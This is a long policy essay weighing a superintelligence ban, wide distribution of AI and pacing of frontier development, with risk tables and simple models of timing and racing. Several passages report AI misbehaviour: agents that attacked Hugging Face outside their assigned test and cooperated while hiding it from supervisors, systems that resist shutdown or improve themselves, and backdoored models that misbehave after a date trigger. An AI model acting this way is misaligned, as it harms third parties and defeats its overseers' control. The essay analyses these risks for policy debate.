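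The incident is much weaker evidence that control is impossible. The agents had been told to hack as part of a test, so attacking the wrong target departed less from their task than it would have for a model asked to book flights. METR, which investigated for OpenAI's August disclosures, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test was scored, and did not describe any attempt to survive or gain power. The agents were also far from superintelligent, and OpenAI contained them once it knew what had happened.

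A supporter of a ban will say that OpenAI would not have recovered if the swarm had been more capable. An opponent will say that developers have now seen a serious failure while they could still correct it, which is the kind of practice that Yudkowsky and Soares think developers will not get.

### Why the ban would have to be worldwide

Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, argues in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* that a superintelligent system would differ from a nuclear weapon, which is an instrument, because it could improve itself, copy itself and resist being shut down. A government can deter a nuclear-armed government, but it could not deter a rogue system in the same way, because the system's first victim might be the country where it started.

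A ban in one country would therefore give its people little protection. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. They estimate that if the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might catch up in a couple of years. Companies face the same problem with their competitors. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined.

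Browne and Miotti are optimistic about a treaty because they think no country has an interest in building something it cannot control. That reasoning applies only to governments that accept that nobody can control a superintelligence. A general who thinks his own engineers could keep one obedient has a strong reason to build it first, and Hunt concedes that military powers have a clear incentive to seek a decisive advantage. The case for a treaty therefore depends as much on persuading governments that they cannot control a superintelligence as on any plan for inspections.

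### Estimates of extinction risk

Supporters of a ban often cite estimates of the risk by prominent researchers and executives. Scher and colleagues collect several, MIRI gives its own leaders' view, and Common Dreams reports Geoffrey Hinton's.

| Who | Estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders | Over 90% | Human extinction, unless governments act aggressively soon |
| Dario Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes catastrophically wrong on the scale of civilisation |
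| Yoshua Bengio (2023) | 20% | AI turns out catastrophically |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10–20% | AI wipes out humanity |
| 38% of researchers in a 2023 survey | At least 10% | An extremely bad outcome such as extinction, if AI outperforms people at all tasks |

These estimates do not all describe the same event. A civilisation-scale catastrophe could leave billions of people alive, and some of the figures depend on how governments act or on what AI becomes able to do. None is based on past cases, because no superintelligence has ever existed, so critics can fairly call them guesses. A table of the estimates shows that many informed people are worried, but readers cannot use it to tell whose estimate is right.

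Supporters reply that the exact probability hardly matters. A 10 percent chance of killing more than 8 billion people means an expected loss of over 800 million lives. Scher and colleagues note that governments already take strict precautions against nuclear accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill far fewer people.

Browne contrasts AI development with the first nuclear test, in 1945. Some physicists had worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. AI developers have no comparable calculation. Supporters of a ban conclude that the burden of proof should fall on developers, who should have to show that the risk is low before they proceed. That is a reasonable rule for an experiment that could kill everyone, but it does not settle whether to ban superintelligence if waiting is also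 dangerous.

### The cost of delay

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from ageing and illness, and a well-controlled superintelligence might cure both. At that rate, about 1.9 billion people would die during a thirty-year ban.

His simplest case compares launching a superintelligence now with never launching one. He assumes that the average person has 40 years left without it. With it, everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 percent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let *x* be the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching increases life expectancy if

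(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever *x* is below about 97 percent. The threshold falls to 33 percent if superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives.

A ban that people can lift later is a choice about when to launch superintelligence, and Bostrom's results for that choice are less extreme. If the risk starts at 20 percent and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, waiting a year lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points. But with 40 years of life left on average, about 2.5 percent of people die during that year, and 80 percent of them would have survived a launch, so the deaths from waiting also come to about 2 percent of people and nearly cancel out the benefit. In the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best wait in this case is 8.1 months.

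If the risk starts at 50 percent, the first year of waiting lowers it by about 5 points, while the loss from the delay is equivalent to only about 1.25 points. A longer delay is therefore worthwhile, and the best wait is 9.4 years. In both cases, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk has fallen to just under 19 percent, a level few people would accept for an ordinary medicine. Such a high risk still looks worth taking because the benefit in the model is so large.

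The same model can support a very long ban. If the risk starts at 95 percent, safety research removes 1 percent of it each year, and people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before, the best wait is about 93 years. Without that discount, it is about 14 years. MIRI's leaders put the risk at around 95 percent and expect slow progress on safety, so part of their disagreement with Bostrom is about facts. Miotti's claim that merely slowing development would do nothing about the threat of extinction goes further than the model does, since extra time reduces the risk if researchers make progress on safety.

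Bostrom also assumes that superintelligence is the main hope of much longer lives. Many supporters of a ban want companies to keep building controllable AI tools for medicine. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing would justify a longer wait, because fewer people would die in the meantime. But a stricter ban would prevent more of those tools, and Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would give up some beneficial AI.

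A long delay could also leave humanity exposed to other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, that a superintelligence might help to prevent. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, concludes that delay tends to reduce total risk if the risk from AI is large relative to other risks, and to increase it otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that a 20-year delay would cut the risk from AI from 10 percent to 5 percent. If all other dangers carry a 0.1 percent chance of extinction each year, the total risk with the delay is 1 − 0.999²⁰ × 0.95, or about 7 percent, which is lower than the 10 percent risk of launching now. If they carry a 0.5 percent chance each year, the total rises to about 14 percent, and launching now is safer.

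The mathematician Olle Haggstrom objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom counts only people alive now, although extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves future generations out and plans to include them in later work. Including them could reverse his result, since a fifty-year delay is tiny compared with the future that extinction would destroy. Haggstrom adds that most people would refuse even a small risk of annihilation in exchange for a thousand years of life, and that Bostrom never mentions consent. He thinks developers should have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population before taking such a gamble.

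### How long the ban would last

The best-known call for a ban, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, includes a version of that demand. Released on 22 October 2025, it called for a prohibition that would last until most scientists agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supports the project. More than 800 prominent people initially signed it, according to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), and the total had reached 71,390 by late July 2026.

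The signatories disagree about much else. They include Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell also signed, as did Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, former US Joint Chiefs chairman Mike Mullen, former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan.

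In the press release, Russell calls the Statement a proposal to require adequate safety measures for a technology that its developers think could cause human extinction, and he denies that it is a ban in the ordinary sense. On this reading, superintelligence would be like a new drug, which a company may sell once it has shown that it is safe.

Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, objected to this condition. According to thezvi, he said he would have stayed silent about a demand never to build superintelligence, but he did not see how existing research could continue under a rule of "until proven safe". Developers may need to study very capable systems to learn how to control them, and a ban could stop them from building those systems. Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the real system, so he would develop it quickly and pause before releasing it. Supporters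 of a ban think the system would be too dangerous even in the laboratory, because it might escape or its owner might release it.

A reader of thezvi's post asked whether any technology had ever met both conditions, and suspected they were an excuse to hold AI back more or less forever. The conditions are vague, since nobody has specified how many scientists make a consensus or whether the public of one country could block a project that the rest of the world wanted. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, replied to critics that people were right to demand a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". But laws against child labour eventually had to define those terms, and the definitions determined whom the laws protected.

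Whether the ban is temporary depends on who decides whether its conditions have been met, and on whether control turns out to be achievable. Some supporters want it to be permanent. Sanders called for a "permanent BAN" in September 2026, according to Axios. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares, who propose a treaty of unlimited duration, seem to want humanity to build superintelligence after a very long delay.

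### Denying the prize to everyone

Some people also support a ban because they fear concentrated power. The public could lose its power to a superintelligence whether the system obeyed its owners or escaped their control. An effective ban would keep superintelligence from everyone, including rival companies and the governments that enforce the ban.

Sanders makes both arguments. He says the companies' leaders admit they are losing control of their technology, and he objects to leaving humanity's future to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". He thinks the public should decide even if the executives are right that they can build the system safely.

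*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published in March, addresses both fears. Its signatories repeat the Statement's two conditions for lifting a ban on superintelligence, and they oppose any AI system designed to improve itself autonomously or resist shutdown. They also oppose AI monopolies, want the economic benefits shared broadly, and demand democratic support for major changes to work and society. By late November 2026, 908 people and 313 organisations had signed, including Bengio, Bannon, Rice and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The technology arm of the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American trade unions, supported the spirit of the principles but also asked for stronger labour rights.

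The additional principles matter because a ban on superintelligence would not prevent a coup that used less capable AI systems. A government could obey the ban and still use permitted systems to watch its citizens and rig an election. Sanders would partly close this gap by also pausing other advanced AI development. The declaration's signatories oppose monopolies and undue corporate influence over regulators, but leave lawmakers to decide how to enforce these principles.

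The argument about the prize also leaves out a third possibility, that developers learn to control very powerful AI and enough people have a share in it that no owner can dominate the rest. Anyone who thinks this is achievable has a reason to spread the technology instead of banning it.

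## The case for distributing AI widely

Supporters of distributing AI widely think the world is safest when nobody's AI is much stronger than everyone else's. They draw an analogy with democracies, which divide power among courts, parliaments and voters because citizens do not trust any ruler to stay benevolent. They see no reason to trust a company or a licensing board with superintelligence either. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in the company's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone* that hoping for a benevolent absolute power has historically turned out badly.

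Supporters usually combine four arguments, the best known of which is about the balance of power. Zuckerberg asks readers to imagine that only one person has a superintelligent lawyer. That person would have an unfair advantage in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had such a lawyer, the merits of the case would matter again. He expects the same in business and politics, where AI agents working for different people would limit what the others could get away with.

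Another argument is that defenders need the tools attackers have. A hospital's technicians can find the holes in their network before a criminal does only if their AI is about as good at hacking as his. Hugging Face said it used a Chinese open-weight model against OpenAI's agents in July because closed models restrict cybersecurity work, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026).

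Outsiders who can examine a model may also find faults that its developer missed or hid. Finally, people who run AI on their own machines are harder to control through it. A company can close a journalist's account or quietly change the answers she gets, but it can't do either if she runs the model on her own computer.

A policy can achieve the goal of one of these arguments but not another. If a government gave two hundred university researchers full access to every frontier model, the public would gain much of the scrutiny but almost none of the independence. A free chatbot gives the hospital's technicians a tool, but the chatbot's owner can withdraw it. A balance of power is the hardest to achieve because the systems must be close enough in strength for one to stop another.

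### OpenAI's reasoning in 2015

In May 2015 Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a project whose technology would belong to the world. The email appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

That December, OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit that would encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents. The founders wanted AI to be "an extension of individual human wills" and, in the announcement now on the company's website, "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible." MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted that sentence as ending "as is possible safely", but the current version omits the safety condition.

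*Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes an account of a dinner at which the founders discussed whether a few AI systems owned by big corporations would be safer than many independent ones. They preferred many, because people already work together to stop criminals and independent AI systems could do the same. *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015) includes an exchange in which the journalist Steven Levy asked whether having many AI systems would help a Dr Evil. Altman replied that most people are good, so their many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, while nothing could counteract a single AI far stronger than the rest.

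Altman's comparison assumes that the good majority can act in time. Police usually catch a murderer before he kills very many people, but a pathogen released without warning, the case that worries Bengio, is harder to contain. The argument therefore depends on defence being roughly as easy as attack.

### Howard's argument against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, developed the case against restricting access in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for frontier models. Many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI or Google.

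Howard compares a general-purpose AI model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people won't use any of them to do harm. A regulator who insists on that guarantee must keep the model from the public and allow only a restricted service. But people inside the company that built the model still have full access to it. They can retrain it, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster, so their advantage grows with each generation.

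Everyone who wants power then has a reason to get the full model. Criminals can steal it or bribe an employee. A large company or a government can train its own, and Howard put the cost at about $100 million in 2023. Ambitious people can seek jobs in the laboratories or on the licensing board. Law-abiding citizens would be one of the few groups without it.

Howard considers two possible futures. If AI progress levels off, licensing will be unnecessary but tolerable. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, licensing will have handed it to a few organisations. So if AI is dangerous enough to seem to justify licensing, choosing who gets a licence is also more dangerous. Howard would instead regulate what people do with AI, by holding them liable for harm and requiring them to disclose when they connect it to sensitive infrastructure. He also prefers securing every machine that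 prints DNA to monitoring every computer.

Howard's proposal is weakest on what happens inside a laboratory. He argues that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, before any customer was involved. Howard could call the test a use, but rules for medical products or power stations would not have covered it. Those rules would also do little about an executive who planted a hidden loyalty in a model during training.

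Howard also thought there was time to wait and learn, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence arriving by 2043 at less than 1 percent. Waiting is harder to defend now that METR has found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before.

### Zuckerberg's changing position

When Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, Zuckerberg wrote that open source would ensure that power "isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies", as quoted in LWN's *Zuckerberg*. He also expected open models to be safer because many people could examine them. By July 2025 he had become more cautious about which models Meta should open, Fortune (2025) reported. Meta then reorganised its AI work and returned to releasing closed models, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*.

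Zuckerberg returned to releasing models openly in August 2026. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a laptop, and he promised to release those of Muse Spark 1.2, its best model. In the accompanying essay, he says the most dangerous scenario for the balance of power is one in which labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves, however responsible their reasons sound. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos would count as an example.

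The essay commits Meta only to releasing "some" open models, and Zuckerberg does not apply the balance-of-power principle everywhere. He wants the United States to keep its lead, partly through export controls that deny advanced chips to foreign labs. For biological threats, he wants governments and other institutions to coordinate the deployment of advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*.

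Other companies made a similar case in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories, including OpenAI, which joined late. The companies concede that developers cannot control weights once they are released, but argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, since outsiders cannot always detect when one has been breached or has failed. Many signatories sell chips, computing or services that become more valuable when good models are cheap, which is a reason to examine their arguments closely but does not refute them.

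### Resilience instead of nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor favor a policy similar to Howard's, but for a different reason. Howard worries about what licensing would do if AI became overwhelmingly powerful, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain a normal technology that spreads slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they contrast nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain a capability, with resilience, which prepares society to limit harm and recover from it.

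They regard nonproliferation as brittle because it can fail as soon as one capable model leaks or one country refuses to cooperate, and by then people may have neglected other defences. Nonproliferation also creates single points of failure. If three companies supply the AI in every bank, hospital and power station, one undiscovered weakness could expose a large part of the economy. Howard cites an earlier analysis in which Narayanan and Kapoor warned that relying on a handful of models could also produce the same outcomes everywhere. For example, if a model wrongly rejects someone for a job, every employer that uses it might reject them.

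Narayanan and Kapoor would put more of the defences close to where harm occurs. When a model is asked to draft an email about an unpaid invoice, nothing in the request shows whether the sender is a business or a fraudster. The recipient's email filter can check the address and the links, and the bank can question an unusual payment. These defences work whichever model wrote the email, including one the authorities did not know existed.

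Resilience works for harms that people can recover from. After a fraud, for example, a bank can fix the weakness and warn other banks. But humanity could not recover from extinction, and a dictator with AI could take over the courts and newspapers that political recovery depends on. Narayanan and Kapoor give these outcomes less weight because they expect AI to change society slowly. Restricting development can also make failures rarer, because inspectors can watch three laboratories much more closely than three thousand. The choice is partly between rare failures that affect everyone and frequent failures that defenders can contain.

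### Whether openness speeds up a dangerous race

Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, answered OpenAI's founders within a week. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who will test his AI for as long as it takes to make it safe, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr Good publishes his work before he finishes testing, Dr Amoral can download it and switch it on, so the least careful person decides when the AI is first used.

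Alexander accepted that openness would make sense if AI improved slowly and was easy to control. He thought it would fail in a "hard takeoff", a jump from weak AI to superintelligence over perhaps a month, because people would have almost no time to use their AIs to check one another. He was also less afraid of a monopoly, because he thought a government would normally notice a company becoming too powerful and break it up. If AI could defeat an army before the government noticed, he thought it would be too dangerous to give away. His argument does not address the case where the government itself is trying to escape the limits on its power.

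Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, conceded in a January 2016 email that open-sourcing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware if takeoff were fast and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI (quoted in Willison, 2024). He concluded that as AI came closer "it will make sense to start being less open." OpenAI later did not release the weights of its leading models.

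In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom distinguishes two problems. The control problem is making AI do what its designers intend, and the political problem is getting the people who hold AI to use it for the common good. Openness may help with the political problem by making a monopoly less likely. But according to Toph's Notes, a reader's summary of the paper, Bostrom is also concerned that openness may speed development and make the race closer, which leaves less time for safety work.

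Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible, which is why Dario Amodei objects to increasingly capable open-weight models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). NVIDIA replies, correctly, that misuse is not unique to open models, but OpenAI could contain its agents in July because it still controlled them. Howard points out that bad regulation can also last for decades if companies profit from it, but a legislature can still repeal a bad licensing law.

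*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman, contains a simple mathematical model of the race. Each team has a fixed capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions slow a team down. That AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, both know this, and each thinks a victory for the other would be as bad as a disaster. If the stronger team chose *s* = 0.5, its score would be 0.4. The weaker team could beat that with a safety level just under 0.2, and it would, because it prefers a nearly 20 percent chance of a safe victory to losing. The stronger team can prevent this only by keeping its score at 0.6, which the weaker team cannot exceed even if it takes no precautions. The stronger team therefore chooses *s*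 = 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

If a third team with a capability of 0.8 joins, the leader must keep its score at 0.8, so its safety level falls to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 percent. The risk rises because the leader has a smaller lead to trade for safety, not because it has become more reckless.

Adding a much weaker third team would not change the risk, so the average case is more informative. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average gap between the best two of *n* teams is 1/(*n* + 1). For teams this hostile, the average risk is *n*/(*n* + 1), or 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, skill matters more than cutting corners, and the average risk falls to 23 percent with two teams and 45 percent with five.

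Less hostile teams take fewer risks. In the two-team example, suppose the weaker team values its rival's safe victory half as much as its own. It would try to overtake only if the leader's safety level went above 0.6, so the leader could reduce the risk from 70 to 40 percent. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger grows when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. Open publication can give teams that knowledge and bring more teams into the race.

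Supporters of distribution can reject the model's assumption that only first place matters. If the second-best AI could still protect its owners, losing would be less frightening and teams would have less reason to abandon precautions. In the model, safety is also only a disadvantage, but a company whose agent steals from its customers will lose business. The model's result is most worrying if recursive self-improvement turns a small lead into a decisive one, because then first place could be all that matters.

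### Weights and computing power

Alexander has since withdrawn part of his objection. He writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* that in 2015 he expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, letting anyone who had one become a frontier laboratory. Making a better model turned out to take enormous computing power, so people who download a model can use it but not improve on it. He is now neutral about open weights, which he says lag the closed frontier by about six months. If the closed models are safe, he expects their owners to have those six months to warn people and prepare.

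Training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. A home graphics card performing 10¹⁴ operations a second without stopping would need about 12,000 years to do the same, so the model's users cannot train a comparable successor at home. Retraining the finished model to change its behaviour takes only a tiny fraction of that computation.

This makes Alexander's race less likely, but it also weakens the claim that open weights spread power. Even with the same model file, a company with a million chips has far more power than a citizen with a laptop, because the company can run millions of copies day and night while the citizen may run one copy slowly.

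Zuckerberg's answer to misuse relies on that inequality. He argued in 2024 that if everyone has similar models, governments and institutions with more computing power can check bad actors with less, according to Hugging Face's *9 Notable Quotes From Mark Zuckerberg's Essay in Favor of Open Source*. The Columbia Journalism Review quotes him as saying that "larger actors can check the power of smaller bad actors." In 2026 he added that defenders will sometimes have more advanced models too. This is a reasonable answer to someone worried about criminals, but a government can use the same advantage against a newspaper or an opposition party, and people who fear concentrated power mainly fear large actors.

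Some supporters want to spread computing power as well. The July letter asks policymakers to expand access to it for start-ups and researchers. Howard suggested that people could pool their gaming graphics cards, although he admitted that this would be difficult to organise on a large scale. Zuckerberg wants Meta to offer free AI agents to billions of people and to auction extra computing power. The free service would spread the benefits widely, but richer customers could still put far more AI to work.

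Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg’s AI Future* objects that using an agent from one of the world's largest platforms does not give a person control over AI. Meta plans a private mode in which even Meta cannot see the user's information. That would make surveillance harder, but Meta would still train the agent and could end the service. Zuckerberg also wants independent directors to approve the safety criteria for Meta's releases, so that he is not the sole decision-maker. But he controls most of the shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

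Open weights still give users some independence that a hosted service does not. A government that wanted to silence a chatbot could pressure its owner, but it would have to search millions of computers to remove a downloaded model. Journalists could use that model to go through leaked documents or check official statistics. This would not stop an army of drones, but it would make the public harder to deceive.

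### AI systems that obey nobody

A balance of power among AI owners works only if their systems obey them. If nobody can control a superintelligence, giving one to each of eight billion people protects none of them. Alexander made this criticism in 2015, pointing out that people who ask who will use a superintelligence assume that somebody can use it.

Zuckerberg also hopes that different AI systems would check one another. But two powerful groups can compete without protecting a weaker third group. In 1520, during his conquest of Mexico, Hernán Cortés defeated a Spanish force sent to arrest him and recruited its soldiers. He captured the Aztec capital the following year. AI systems might also cooperate, as OpenAI's agents did while trying to hide it from their supervisors.

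Copies of a model tend to share its faults, so a billion agents built on five models provide far fewer than a billion independent checks. Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one system turns against its owner, but less likely that all of them do. In a hypothetical case where ten developers' systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one does is about 40 percent, and the chance that all do is less than one in a trillion. Whether those odds favour distribution depends on whether the sound systems can stop a rogue one before it does its damage. Real developers' failures would also be linked, because they use similar methods and often train models on the outputs of other models, a practice called distillation that Zuckerberg wants to protect.

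Zuckerberg acknowledges that recursive self-improvement could destroy the balance. He writes that an AI that improved its own efficiency might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity. With 1 percent of the world's computing power, it would then have the equivalent of 100 units against 99 for everyone else combined. He hopes several laboratories would reach this stage together, and wants companies to reserve most of their computing for goals that people set. But in this example people already direct 99 percent of the computing and still fall behind. They would need to obtain the same improvement quickly or stop the system before it got that far.

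Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute responded to the essay by calling for a pause on advanced AI and a turn towards controllable tools, as Fortune (2026) reported. He described Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment". Zuckerberg does accept that laboratories should coordinate and adjust if a self-improving system shows signs of harmful behaviour, but they could do so only if they recognised the signs and were still able to intervene.

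Supporters reply that wide scrutiny makes such a failure less likely. Zuckerberg argues that people will not trust agents with their private affairs unless the agents serve them. He concludes that if billions of people use and scrutinise these agents, developers must have solved alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals people intend.

Public use would reveal many ordinary faults, but it cannot prove that a system will stay obedient once it has more power. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave only after the date changed. Millions of people could have used those models before then without any reason to distrust them.

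Researchers who can look inside a model have a better chance of finding hidden flaws, as the auditing experiment by Marks and colleagues showed. This supports openness, but the successful teams also had the training data, which companies that publish weights often withhold. Governments could get much of the same scrutiny without making the weights public by requiring companies to give independent researchers full access to closed models.

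## The case for slowing the frontier and sharing the rest

Other proposals would slow frontier development and share something other than the most powerful models. Their supporters think the danger comes mainly from how fast the most capable systems improve and how freely they act, while much of the benefit comes from things that are safer to share, such as medicines, narrow tools, income and votes. Their position is more than a compromise between Yudkowsky and Zuckerberg because it depends on its own claims, mainly that a few extra years would make AI much safer and that developers can separate the useful parts of AI from the dangerous ones.

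### What pacing would involve

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to Willison, it had 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, now at Safe Superintelligence. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the aim as having the means to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

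The think tank IFP finds three claims in the statement: companies are close to fully automating AI research, this would pose serious risks, and building the option to slow down is a good response. Someone who doubts that full automation is close can still want the option as a precaution. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, argues that companies and governments that do not prepare will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

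In September, Dario Amodei called for a slowdown to begin, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI's help with AI research had sharply accelerated progress since about the summer, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could attack targets nobody had given them. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He wanted companies to keep training models, but slowly enough to make each one safe and let outsiders confirm that it was.

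His plan starts with embedded evaluators, outside inspectors who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. They would examine how the company trains its models, as well as the finished models, and report incidents. Some banks already have government supervisors working alongside their staff. AI companies in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause.

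Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis expressed support, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Musk wrote only "Dario is right", and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that this does not commit him to any policy. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, however, President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

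On 30 November Amodei followed with an outline for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* sets out his proposals. Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally, and let evaluators work inside the company. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies would also have to meet safety thresholds before making their models more capable, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.

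The waiting period would matter most if AI research became very fast. Suppose a company needs 120 days to develop each new model with the help of the last one, and makes no progress while it waits. A 90-day wait would lengthen each generation to 210 days, so progress would be a little over half as fast. If AI cut the development time to 10 days, the same wait would lengthen each generation tenfold, to 100 days. However fast the research became, the company could complete only about four generations a year. But the wait would apply only to a model much more capable than the one before, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. A company might therefore avoid it by improving its models in many small steps.

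Such a rule needs a common measure of capability. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested one on the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, as NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) explains. A model that gave each actual next word a probability of 1 in 8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower perplexity.

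According to Diario TI, Pachocki has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not reflect gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Its plan relies on agreement among the companies, whereas Amodei wants a law.

### Whether slowing down removes the danger

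Miotti objects that pacing only delays superintelligence, so the threat of extinction remains. Amodei replies that safety researchers need time, and that they can now use it well. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because studying that year's weak models to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can observe these faults and try to correct them. Amodei believes an extra year or two spent on alignment would greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists other uses he sees for the time, including longer testing and research into what happens inside a model, known as interpretability.

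Whether he is right depends on how much work remains. Suppose dangerous systems are two years away at the present pace, and researchers need three years to learn to control them. Halving the pace would give them four years, which is enough. If they need thirty years, the same slowdown would only postpone the disaster by two years. AI also helps with safety research, so slowing AI could slow some of that research too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi complains that Amodei does not explain why he thinks companies can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

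Amodei's safety thresholds partly address Miotti's concern. They would stop companies from training or deploying models above a certain capability unless safety had improved to match. If safety research failed, a regulator who applied this rule strictly would never let anyone past the threshold, so the rule would in effect be a ban.

Miotti still has reason to doubt that a regulator would be so strict. By the time a company reached the threshold, it might have spent billions of dollars and have customers waiting, and a vague definition of sufficient safety would make it easier for the regulator to give in. A law that forbids superintelligence outright would leave less room for such pressure.

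### Promises and pauses

AI companies have promised before to stop if their models became too dangerous. Senator Bernie Sanders's office notes in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Anthropic said in 2023 it would pause scaling or delay deployment if its technology advanced faster than its safeguards, and that OpenAI and Meta made similar promises in 2025.

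In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise by changing its Responsible Scaling Policy so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. There is a case for this exception, because a careful company that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But the exception applies in a close race, when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. Since the median lead in Epoch AI's count lasted about seven weeks, the race may be close most of the time.

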